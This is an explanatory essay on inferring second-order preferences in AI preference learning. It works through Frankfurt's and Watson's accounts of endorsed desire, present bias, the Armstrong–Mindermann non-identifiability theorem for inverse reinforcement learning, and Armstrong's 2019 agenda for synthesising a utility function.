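# Inferring Meta-Preferences from Behaviour in AI Preference Learning

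## Preferences about preferences, and what it would mean to learn them

A meta-preference, or second-order preference, is a preference about one's own preferences. A person who wants to watch another video has a first-order preference, which is a preference about actions or outcomes. If she also wishes she did not want to watch it, that wish is a meta-preference. Philosophers first discussed such wishes mainly in debates about free will. Meta-preferences matter for artificial intelligence because many AI systems infer what people want from what they do, and a record of someone's behaviour rarely shows whether she wanted to have the preference she acted on.

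Three hypothetical people let an AI assistant make most of their daily decisions, such as what to eat, which messages to answer first, and how to spend a free evening. The willing delegator is glad to hand these decisions over. The unwilling delegator hands them over just as often but wishes she wanted to make them herself. The indifferent delegator has no view on whether he would like to be someone who delegates. Their delegation records are identical. An assistant that learns only from these records will treat all three alike, so it will probably get steadily better at serving a habit the unwilling delegator would rather lose.

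### Frankfurt's addicts

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). First-order desires are desires to do or not to do something, and many of them never lead to action. Frankfurt uses "will" only for the desire that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition, which is narrower, when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

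To show the difference, Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to desire the drug himself so that he can know what craving is like. He does not want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he could not if the craving came. The philosopher Greenspan draws a related distinction for smokers. A smoker who does not want to act on her craving may or may not want to be rid of it, and readers of Frankfurt often confuse the two. An endorsed desire is a desire that a person has and, by her own meta-preferences, wants to have or to act on. As the doctor shows, a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it.

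Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same physical addiction, all of whom take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict wants to take it, wants to refrain, and wants to act on the second desire, but never does. The "wanton" addict may have the same two conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade he would try to revive it.

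The three delegators resemble the three addicts, though not exactly. The unwilling addict already has a desire to refrain, but it is too weak. Frankfurt thinks she must have it, because nobody can coherently want a desire to move her to action unless she has that desire to some degree. The unwilling delegator, however, wishes she *wanted* to decide for herself, and she can wish that while feeling no pull toward deciding at all. If she feels some pull, she will now and then plan her own evening, or start to, but if she feels none, her behaviour may show no trace of the wish.

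People can also have "no view" in more than one way. Frankfurt's wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants but ignores the question of what he would like to want. Frankfurt allows that ordinary adults are sometimes like this. But a person whose second-order desires are in unresolved conflict has no second-order volition either. Someone torn about delegating and someone who has never thought about it both lack a settled meta-preference, and a learning system built to find one in every user will wrongly attribute one to each of them.

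The addicts behave identically only in taking the drug. The unwilling addict tries hard to overcome his craving, while the willing addict would work to restore his if it faded. Behaviour aimed at a desire, rather than at the thing desired, seems the natural place to look for meta-preferences. But it can be misread, since the doctor would stop himself from acting on a craving he is pleased to have.

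### Why should the higher desire count for more?

Watson (1975) raised the main objection in *Free Agency*. A second-order desire is itself just a desire, so it enters a conflict as one more contender, with no special status. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, in which case she is a wanton one level up, and appealing to third-order desires only moves the problem up another level.

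Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He answered in 1971 that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders at once. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want to concentrate, he can properly reply that the question does not arise, because in committing himself he has already decided that nothing remains to be asked. Watson found this arbitrary because it ends the regress without giving a reason for stopping there. He added that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to courses of action, and the hierarchy of desires becomes secondary.

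Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recounts how Frankfurt returned to the problem more than once. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" Frankfurt compared the committed person to someone checking a sum. She could always add the column up again, but stopping is not arbitrary if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992) he turned to satisfaction, a state in which nothing in the person inclines her to change her condition. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the later Frankfurt asks only that a person accept a desire, which she can do without approving of it. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak and fits badly with Frankfurt's own picture of a person as taking an active part in forming his will.

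The analogy with the sum explains why a person may stop asking. It less clearly explains why the point where she stops has authority over her other desires, because a sum has a correct answer that repeated checks can agree on, and her wishes about herself may not. Satisfaction would also be hard for an observer to detect, because someone who has no inclination to change looks much the same from outside as someone who has given up trying.

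Watson's alternative separates valuing from desiring. A woman may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without valuing the drowning at all. On this view, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a calm and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. Watson concedes that most people have not fully worked out such a scheme, and that the line between valuing and desiring will not be easy to draw "in behavioral terms", because valuing something consists partly in being disposed to pursue it. So following Watson instead of Frankfurt does not give a learning system an easier target.

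We can say that the unwilling delegator has a meta-preference without settling this dispute, but anyone who wants an assistant to act on it has to take a position. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) takes the cautious position that people's meta-preferences need a place in any account of their interests, but that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. That seems right, and it makes the task harder, because the assistant needs to know the strength of each preference as well as its content.

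### How AI systems learn what people want

AI systems learn preferences from several kinds of evidence, including choices, ratings and demonstrations. A music service uses choices when it logs what a listener plays and recommends similar songs, or songs played by people with similar histories. It uses ratings when a listener presses a "like" button. Developers of language models also collect ratings by asking people which of two answers is better, then train a scoring model to give the preferred answer the higher score. In a demonstration, a person carries out a task, such as driving through a town, and the system infers what she was trying to achieve.

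Choices directly yield a revealed preference, the economists' term for the ranking of options that would make a person's observed choices the best available. Franklin and colleagues report that recommendation platforms have largely abandoned systems that use ratings, because these predicted users' behaviour less well. Yet ratings might carry some information about meta-preferences in just the sort of case where they predict behaviour poorly, such as when a viewer rates a video badly and then watches ten more like it.

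Inverse reinforcement learning is the most explicit version of learning from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or outcome, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function the agent is pursuing. It needs a planner, which is the rule, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The system proposes a reward function, works out what the planner would do with it, compares that with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the reward function. Franklin and colleagues note that the common choices of planner are a rational one, which always takes the best option, and a noisily rational one, which tends to take better options but sometimes makes mistakes.

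Given a delegator's record and the assumption that the delegator plans rationally, such a system will infer for all three people that delegating carries more reward than deciding for oneself. This is more or less correct for the willing delegator. For the unwilling delegator, it correctly identifies the desire that moves her but leaves out her desire about that desire, which a reward function over meals and evenings cannot represent. An engineer could add the person's states of mind to what the function scores, but the system would then need separate values for delegating gladly and delegating reluctantly, and the record does not show which occasions were which.

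Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Under stated assumptions, data identify a quantity when they are consistent with only one value of it. (Frankfurt's talk of a person "identifying with" a desire is unrelated.) Here the same record is consistent with three different meta-preferences, or with two and with having none. Ordinary preferences raise a similar problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that observation cannot yield both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality without normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or an error, which observation cannot supply.

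### Four gaps between act and wish

Suppose the unwilling delegator mentions that she would rather make her own decisions. Her remark shows that her behaviour and her wishes differ, but it doesn't explain why. There are at least four possible explanations, which call for different responses: a factual mistake, present bias, an unendorsed desire, and a change of mind.

The simplest cause of a gap between what people choose and what they want is a factual mistake. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) give the example of workers who put all their retirement savings into their employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate that stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so the investment reveals confusion about risk and may not reveal any taste for it. Similarly, the delegator may wrongly believe that the assistant chooses better than she does. Correcting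 that belief should close the gap without changing her desires.

Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, so that a person reverses plans made in advance when the moment comes. Economists often model it by multiplying costs and benefits at times 0, 1, 2 and so on by the weights

1, βδ, βδ², …

where β and δ are both greater than 0 and at most 1. The factor δ discounts each further period at a steady rate. The factor β applies once, to everything that is not happening now. When β = 1 the model reduces to ordinary discounting at a constant rate.

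Beshears and colleagues work through a case with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. An investment costs 4 units of well-being and returns 6 units one period later. Seen from a distance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β halves them both:

−(1/2)(4) + (1/2)(6) = +1

The person wants to invest. When the moment arrives, the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still in the future:

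−4 + (1/2)(6) = −1

Now she does not. Without present bias (β = 1), the investment would be worth +2 at both times and she would carry out her plan. With β = 1/2 and a cost of 4, any benefit between 4 and 8 produces the same reversal.

She invests if she can bind herself beforehand, and never otherwise. She may therefore want a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises her own later choices. She has what Beshears and colleagues call "two competing sets of revealed preferences", and her choices do not determine which set represents her interests. Beshears and colleagues conclude that determining this requires a further normative assumption.

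The far-sighted set will often be the one she endorses, but the formula doesn't imply this, because β measures how heavily she weighs the present, not whether she approves of doing so. For example, a person may plan sober evenings, abandon the plan every time, and like the side of herself that abandons it.

A person can also have a desire she does not endorse without any present bias. She knows the facts and would choose the same thing a week ahead, but she would rather not want it. Franklin and colleagues mention people who harbour racist or sexist instincts that they desire not to have. Such an instinct may be stable over time, so a test that looks for reversals between early and late choices would miss it. If the unwilling delegator is in this position, better information will not help her, and choosing in advance will only reproduce the habit.

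The last possibility is that she has changed her mind. In January she may have wanted to make her own decisions, but by June she may be content to delegate. An assistant that compares her January statement with the June record would wrongly find a current conflict, and it would be a mistake to hold her to the old wish.

It is hard to tell a change of mind from a lapse because desires can affect judgement. Watson describes desires that, while they last, "color" what a person is inclined to call good. The person judges otherwise before and after, and when calm regrets having been swayed. This suggests checking whether the new opinion survives once the desire has subsided. The test is workable for a craving that comes and goes, but a habit of delegating that fills every day may never subside long enough for the test to be applied.

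These causes can occur together. The unwilling delegator may overrate the assistant, put off the effort of deciding until tomorrow, and dislike her own wish to avoid that effort. Correcting her belief about the assistant would then remove only part of the gap.

### Endorsed desires and a person's interests

Behavioural economists usually contrast revealed preferences with normative preferences, which Beshears and colleagues define as the preferences that represent a person's actual interests. Normative preferences differ from meta-preferences because a person may endorse a desire that harms her. The willing addict, for example, endorses a craving that may well be ruining his health. Frankfurt says explicitly that second-order volitions need not express a moral view and that people can form them capriciously, without serious thought. A person may also reject a desire that serves her interests,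 as when an exhausted worker is ashamed of wanting the rest she needs.

An assistant could therefore satisfy one without satisfying the other. If years of delegating weaken the willing delegator's judgement, it may be in her interests to decide more for herself, even though she endorses every request she makes. Help aimed at her normative preferences would then push her to make decisions she is glad to hand over.

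Much evidence bears on both notions but does not distinguish between them. Beshears and colleagues cite American figures in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit and 41% had tried and failed in the previous year, stopping for at least a day. They argue from these figures that self-reports should carry some weight in judgements about people's interests. A smoker who says she wants to quit may mean that she would rather not have the craving. She may equally mean that she wants to live longer, which is an ordinary first-order desire and implies no view about the craving itself.

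Franklin and colleagues argue for a closer connection between normative preferences and meta-preferences. Many fields define a person's normative preferences, or true interests, as what she would prefer with full information, time to reflect and no pressure. But they argue that the choice of those conditions is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their real preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life. If they are right, an economist cannot fully specify someone's normative preferences without consulting her meta-preferences. The two would still differ, because a person can accept calm, informed reflection as the proper test of her interests, see that one of her desires fails it, and want to keep the desire anyway.

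## Why behaviour alone does not settle which desires are endorsed

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018), showed that even a complete record of the unwilling delegator's behaviour, in every mood and with every assistant on the market, would not be enough to determine what she wants. This problem arises even for her ordinary preferences about meals, messages and evenings, one level below her meta-preferences.

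### Splitting behaviour into wanting and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a human as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function, where R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. Given R, the planner returns a policy π, which is a complete rule for what the person does in every situation she could meet:

p(R) = π

The reward function R contains everything the person wants, and the planner p contains all her good sense, bias and forgetfulness. The observer sees only her policy π, but in this set-up he sees all of it, so he knows what she would do in any situation. He also knows how the world would respond. A situation can include everything that happened before it, so π also covers her habits and changes of mind. He has to split π back into a planner and a reward function, and any pair with p(R) = π is compatible with the evidence.

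For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

That planner is a silly one, but nothing in the behaviour excludes it. So the record puts no restriction at all on what the person wants. Probabilities don't rescue the observer either. To work out how likely her behaviour is under a given reward function, he has to average over planners:

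P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term is his opinion about how people plan, and he needs it before the behaviour can tell him anything about R.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour cannot reveal whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because doubling changes no choice. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. Not knowing the agent's planner, which turns rewards into actions, is a more serious problem because observing more environments may not resolve it.

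The ignorance also has a price. Regret is the difference between the total reward an assistant could have earned for someone and the total it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Everitt and colleagues had proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy σ the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible:

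max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ · max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

The half arises because every reward function has a negative. Suppose that under R the best policy scores +5 and the worst scores −5, and that no reward function has a wider spread. The assistant's policy scores some v in between. If R is correct, the policy's regret is 5 − v. If −R is correct, all the scores change sign and its regret is 5 + v. The two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is half the largest possible regret.

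This is a worst-case bound for an assistant that assumes nothing about how people plan. Nobody builds such an assistant, so the practical question is how much an assistant needs to assume.

### Four readings of one record

The least demanding assumption would be a general preference for the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. This is Occam's razor, the usual way around No Free Lunch theorems such as Theorem 1. The paper's main claim is that it does not work here, because some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd.

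Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the planner produces π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing. In the greedy pair, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward, so its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

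Suppose the record shows that a woman lets her assistant plan every evening. The table gives the three degenerate readings of this behaviour and a more sensible one, whose numbers come from Beshears and colleagues' example of a present-biased investor.

| Reading | Planner | Reward for delegating | Reward for deciding herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | delegates whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |
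| Greedy | takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Present-biased | halves everything later than tonight | 0 | −4 tonight, +6 tomorrow |

All four readings predict the same behaviour in the evenings, but they call for very different behaviour from an assistant. It should take over more decisions if the greedy reading is right, and hand decisions back if the anti-greedy or present-biased reading is right. If the indifferent reading is right, nothing it does matters to her.

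For a single repeated choice like this one, the greedy reading is just the revealed preference: she delegates, so she wants to. It looks degenerate only when applied to a whole policy, where it assigns a reward of 1 to every mistyped message and forgotten umbrella, so nothing she does can count as a mistake.

The sensible reading has a twin as well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward before planning, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

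−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and the pair (−p, −R) fits the record exactly as well as (p, R). In the example, the twin is a woman for whom deciding brings +4 tonight and −6 tomorrow, and whose planning runs backwards. An assistant that believed this would take every decision away from her for her own good.

### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the simplicity of the readings using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. One more instruction (apply p to R) turns any compatible pair into π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. A few lines of code also turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy reward, for example, needs only a wrapper that checks whether an action is the one π would take and returns 1 or 0. The degenerate pairs are therefore always within a few lines of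 the simplest explanation.

The same goes for the negated version, which adds only a couple of minus signs. The standard weighting halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a negated version two bits longer would be a quarter as probable as the original. At those odds, an observer can't safely ignore the possibility that he has someone's wishes backwards.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to run π once for every available action, but not against the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as π. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then divide the situations into two groups and use the indifferent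 pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these results "semi-formal" partly because program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes pages. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions between pairs add at most c to a program's length, for some c that seems "intuitively low enough". Given such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum length and that negation adds little length. They do not prove which languages are reasonable, which is a long-standing open problem. I would not put much weight on this gap, since a minus sign is short in any ordinary programming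 language.

The other gap is wider. To show that Occam's razor picks the wrong answer, one also has to show that the sensible pair is not near the minimum complexity, and this is a conjecture. A "sensible" pair is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, which nobody can define formally. A formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. Armstrong and Mindermann offer evidence that the sensible pair carries a lot of information that π lacks. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs the person never errs, and under the anti-greedy pair she errs by one unit at every step. A sensible pair has to specify where she errs and by how much. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get such details right for every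 bias in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple recipe for rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, so this does not show that something much simpler generates the same behaviour. If brains work by combining something like a planner with something like a reward, the sensible pair could be the shortest description of π, with the degenerate pairs slightly longer. The argument from negation would still hold, because the negated pair would be only a couple of symbols longer than the sensible one.

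### Adding the meta-level

Armstrong and Mindermann prove nothing about meta-preferences. The extension to them is an inference from the set-up, though a short one.

Let M be the person's meta-preferences, so that we model her as a triple (p, R, M) with p(R, M) = π. The proof of Theorem 1 applies unchanged, since for any R and M, a planner that ignores both and returns π will fit. The negation trick also works. Let p′ be the planner that flips the sign of M before using it, so that p′(R, M) = p(R, −M). Then p′(R, −M) = p(R, M) = π. With R unchanged, the same behaviour therefore fits both a woman who endorses her wish to delegate and one who rejects it, and the two accounts differ in length by about one minus sign.

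Collecting better data on behaviour does not solve this problem, because π is the *whole* policy. It already includes the unwilling delegator's complaints about her habit, her regrets on Sundays, any app she pays for to lock herself out of the assistant, and whatever she would say if a friend asked her about the habit in confidence. The greedy pair accounts for these by assigning her a reward of 1 for complaining and another for buying the lock. Adding the meta-level introduces another unknown but no data from outside behaviour that could determine it.

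The willing and the unwilling delegator still behave differently. One would pay to restore a fading wish to delegate and the other would pay to be rid of it, so their full policies differ, and an observer with enough data could tell them apart. But the observer could not say which of them is the willing one without an assumption such as "people usually pay for what they want", which is a claim about planners.

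Inferring meta-preferences may also require an assumption beyond those used to infer preferences. Suppose an engineer assumes that the delegator plans rationally, and infers that delegating carries more reward for her than deciding herself. If her meta-preferences, M, have no effect on what she does, her behaviour is compatible with any M. If M does affect her behaviour, the engineer must specify how, for instance by assuming that people's calm remarks about their own desires are usually sincere.

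### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions would make it possible to infer preferences from data. These assumptions would be weaker than noisy rationality, which they regard as too strong because people err systematically, but stronger than simplicity, which they regard as too weak.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give an encouraging case. A doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from missing one. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she starts treating at 20%, then c = 0.2, and she counts a missed heart attack as four times as bad as needless treatment. The method depends on doubtful cases, because if every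 diagnosis were certain, any value of c would fit her decisions. Laidlaw and Russell can also recover c exactly from some doctors who decide badly, such as one who ignores part of the evidence, provided that she picks the best rule among those she considers.

The analysis also assumes that the doctor always prefers a correct decision to a wrong one. This rules out the negated twin, a doctor who wants to be wrong but chooses the actions that least serve that aim. The assumption is hard to dispute in an emergency room, where everyone agrees on what a correct decision is, but people don't agree in the same way about how much of one's life to delegate. The doctor's threshold also reveals only how cautious she is, not whether she wishes she were less cautious.

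Another option is to learn the planner from behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends. The paper cites earlier work that estimated people's driving skill by using the fact that hitting obstacles is bad. This works if people plan the same way on tasks where the reward is unknown. For meta-preferences, the training data would have to come from people whose endorsed desires were already known by other means.

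It is tempting to think that R follows once the planner is known. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) posits as much, but the indifferent planner is a counterexample, since it fits every reward. Standard planners leave gaps too. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the problem across economics and machine learning, and start by counting. With S situations and A actions, behaviour supplies S(A − 1) numbers, while the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about consequences involve

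1 + S(A − 1) + S²A

For 10 situations and 2 actions, this leaves 10 numbers to determine 211 unknowns. They also point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability reproduces any behaviour perfectly. This is close to the greedy pair, though it looks more reasonable.

Economists usually close the gap by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Experiments can help. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its rewards up to a constant. If the delegator plans as the model assumes, we could narrow down what she wants by changing what delegating leads to and watching her again. But the proof assumes the planner is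 known, so Theorem 1 still applies.

The chosen planner may be only roughly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity remains for the most common planners, and the exact conditions under which real behaviour can depart from each before the inferred reward goes wrong. Skalse and Abate expect that nobody will ever remove ambiguity and error entirely, except possibly in very narrow domains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that when the assumed planner is wrong, the procedure still has a well-defined reward to find, but that reward may not be the person's own, so an engineer could get a stable result that is wrong about what the person wants.

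When many rewards fit the data, most existing methods pick an arbitrary one from this feasible set and treat it as the true reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead propose choosing the action whose worst-case loss across the feasible set is smallest. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task.

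Suppose only the present-biased reading and its negated counterpart remain, so that each evening the delegator plans herself is worth either +2 or −2 to her overall. Over ten evenings, an assistant that lets her plan k of them loses 2(10 − k) if the value is +2 and 2k if it is −2. The safest choice is to let her plan five, which loses 10 either way, half of the worst possible loss of 20. If nothing is assumed about the planner, every reward is feasible, and the 2017 regret bound becomes a lower limit on how uninformative behaviour is. The newer work adds a way to calculate how much each assumption about the planner helps.

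An agent's beliefs can also be unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, and examines what an AI system might do in new conditions when that model is uncertain. The delegator who overrates her assistant is a human example of the same problem.

All these results concern rewards for actions and situations. To apply them to a meta-preference, someone would first have to specify a model of how meta-preferences affect behaviour, and the same questions about error would apply to that model.

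### Do people not manage this every day?

People constantly judge what others want and when others make mistakes, and their judgements often agree. If a colleague sleeps through his alarm and misses his train, hardly anyone concludes that he wanted to miss it. This agreement looks like evidence that the problem can be solved.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the observation but draw a different lesson from it. No Free Lunch theorems apply to humans too, so people who agree must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay that builds on their paper, compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to something to predict it. But we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them. Successful prediction therefore can't confirm the attribution,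 since all four readings of the delegator predict her behaviour equally well.

An engineer could still copy the shared assumptions, for example by training a system on people's judgements about one another. That seems reasonable for alarms and trains, but weaker where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann collect examples of such disagreement. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people say about their own values. People are likely to disagree about endorsement too. Observers who agree that the colleague overslept by mistake may well disagree about whether a contented delegator has anything to regret.

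### Looking inside

Theorem 1 is about behaviour, and two people with the same policy can differ internally. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice's hand loses only if Bob has exactly the right two cards, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

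Alice's call is consistent with two different algorithms. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Someone who could read her algorithm would know which one she was using, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, but nothing in a brain is labelled.

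In a comment under a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it would help only with a further function that maps the brain's state to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Choosing that function is also a normative assumption, but it may be easier to defend because it can refer to how a desire arises and what the person thinks about it, as well as what she does.

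Looking inside the brain helps identify endorsed desires, because a wish that leaves no trace in behaviour may still be present as a thought. But somebody has to specify which thoughts count. Frankfurt's second-order desires are different from Watson's values, and the same brain could contain one without the other. Armstrong's later research agenda also looks at internal evidence, starting from partial preferences, which are the comparisons people make inside their mental models.

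## Armstrong's proposal for combining partial preferences and meta-preferences

In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda meant to get around the impossibility theorem he had proved with Mindermann. He sketches a procedure that starts with one person at one moment and produces a utility function. This function assigns a number to every way the world and her own life could go, with higher numbers for what she prefers. Meta-preferences have a separate role in the procedure, so it also covers how an assistant should treat the unwilling delegator's wish after identifying it.

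The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences, the comparisons of two situations along one dimension that she makes in her own mental models.
2. Fill the gaps by working out how she would answer short hypothetical questions.
3. Give each preference a weight, group similar ones, extend each group to situations she has never considered, put everything on a common scale and add it up.
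4. Let her meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.
5. Let any meta-preferences she has about the procedure itself change how the earlier steps work.

The Future of Life Institute, in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), described Armstrong's proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions. He estimated a 10% or slightly higher chance that it would lead to safe AI, and was 95% confident that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches.

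### Why look inside the head

Behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, so Armstrong defines preferences using the comparisons people make in their mental models. For example, a woman who avoids an alley because she might get mugged there is comparing two walks home that differ only in whether she is mugged. Armstrong counts this comparison as a partial preference whether or not it changes her route. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not rule out this kind of definition.

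Armstrong acknowledges that calling such comparisons preferences is a normative assumption, since no fact about the world requires it. The assumption also conflicts with versions of functionalism in which two minds that behave alike in every situation must want the same things.

Armstrong treats what a mental model is about as an empirical question. A variable in the woman's head represents "being rich" if knowing its value helps to predict how rich she is. Several internal variables may pass this test, but in ordinary life they rise and fall together, so it hardly matters which one the system picks. However, a system with enough freedom could overfit, because it could always construct an elaborate internal variable that happens to track wealth.

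Some of these models are subconscious, and Armstrong suggests treating aliefs, gut-level attitudes that can conflict with a person's beliefs, as subconscious partial preferences. Most people fear touching fire and don't want to lose that fear, while someone afraid of flying may well wish she weren't. Amusement park rides are a harder case, since a rider doesn't want crippling fear but would be disappointed to feel perfectly safe. She endorses some of the fear and rejects the rest, so a system that sorted her desires into endorsed and unendorsed would misclassify her fear either way.

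### Questions one step from ordinary life

At any moment a person is making very few comparisons, perhaps none, and watching her for longer still reveals far too few. Armstrong therefore adds the comparisons she would make if someone asked. *A theory of human values* (2019), his earlier sketch of the project, includes the example of Mr Y, who never walks past a certain restaurant but would have wanted sushi if he had. Armstrong counts this hypothetical desire for sushi as one of Mr Y's preferences.

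Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", which are questions that a person can answer from roughly her present state of mind, without a long description that might sway her. "If the assistant were down tonight, would you enjoy planning the evening?" would qualify, but not if it followed an hour's lecture on autonomy, because the lecture could create the preference that the question was meant to measure. He also separates simple answers from composite ones, in which a question sets off a chain of reasoning through several mental models.

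This restriction distinguishes the agenda from proposals that rely on ideal reflection. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Armstrong discards the answers people would give under such conditions because they will endorse almost anything if their circumstances are strange enough. But if someone already wishes that her preferences were more like the ones she would have after ideal reflection, that wish counts as a meta-preference because she holds it in ordinary life.

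The designer makes several decisions here on the person's behalf. The designer can ask the person about extreme cases, such as what to do if plants were conscious, but Armstrong would give the answers less weight however certain the person felt. He is also wary of conditional meta-preferences such as "if I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to want it". Taken literally, this one would allow all the lengthy persuasion that the one-step rule excludes. He accepts a conditional preference only when its condition can be met by a small amount of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person.

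### From comparisons to a utility function

Partial preferences apply to few situations, so the next step is to extend them. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in every possible world, without implying a preference about anything else in those worlds. Armstrong expects clustering algorithms to do much of this extension, and meta-preferences can guide them. If a person strongly wants to be unbiased, for example, her own idea of bias is a useful way to group her preferences.

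The extended preferences will conflict, and Armstrong resolves the conflicts by taking a weighted sum of the preferences. He thinks compromise is nearly always possible. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

A weighted sum needs a common scale, which is hard to choose. In an example about population ethics, Armstrong scales each utility function by the difference between the highest and lowest values the person could bring about. A commenter objected that two people with identical wishes would then get different results if one was more capable. Armstrong agreed, and added that the effect would be huge for someone about to program a powerful AI. Another commenter imagined a thousand weak preferences, each meant to range from 0 to 1. If one were defined incorrectly and reached a million in some unforeseen situation,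 the AI would pursue that situation and neglect the other 999 preferences.

Armstrong agreed, and said that a smoothed minimum would be safer than a sum. For two utilities x and y, a standard version is

−(1/λ) log(e^(−λx) + e^(−λy))

which comes close to the smaller of the two when λ is large. Adding 9 and 1 gives the same total as adding 5 and 5, but the minimum is 1 in one case and 5 in the other, so an AI that maximises the minimum will not give up one thing to get more of another.

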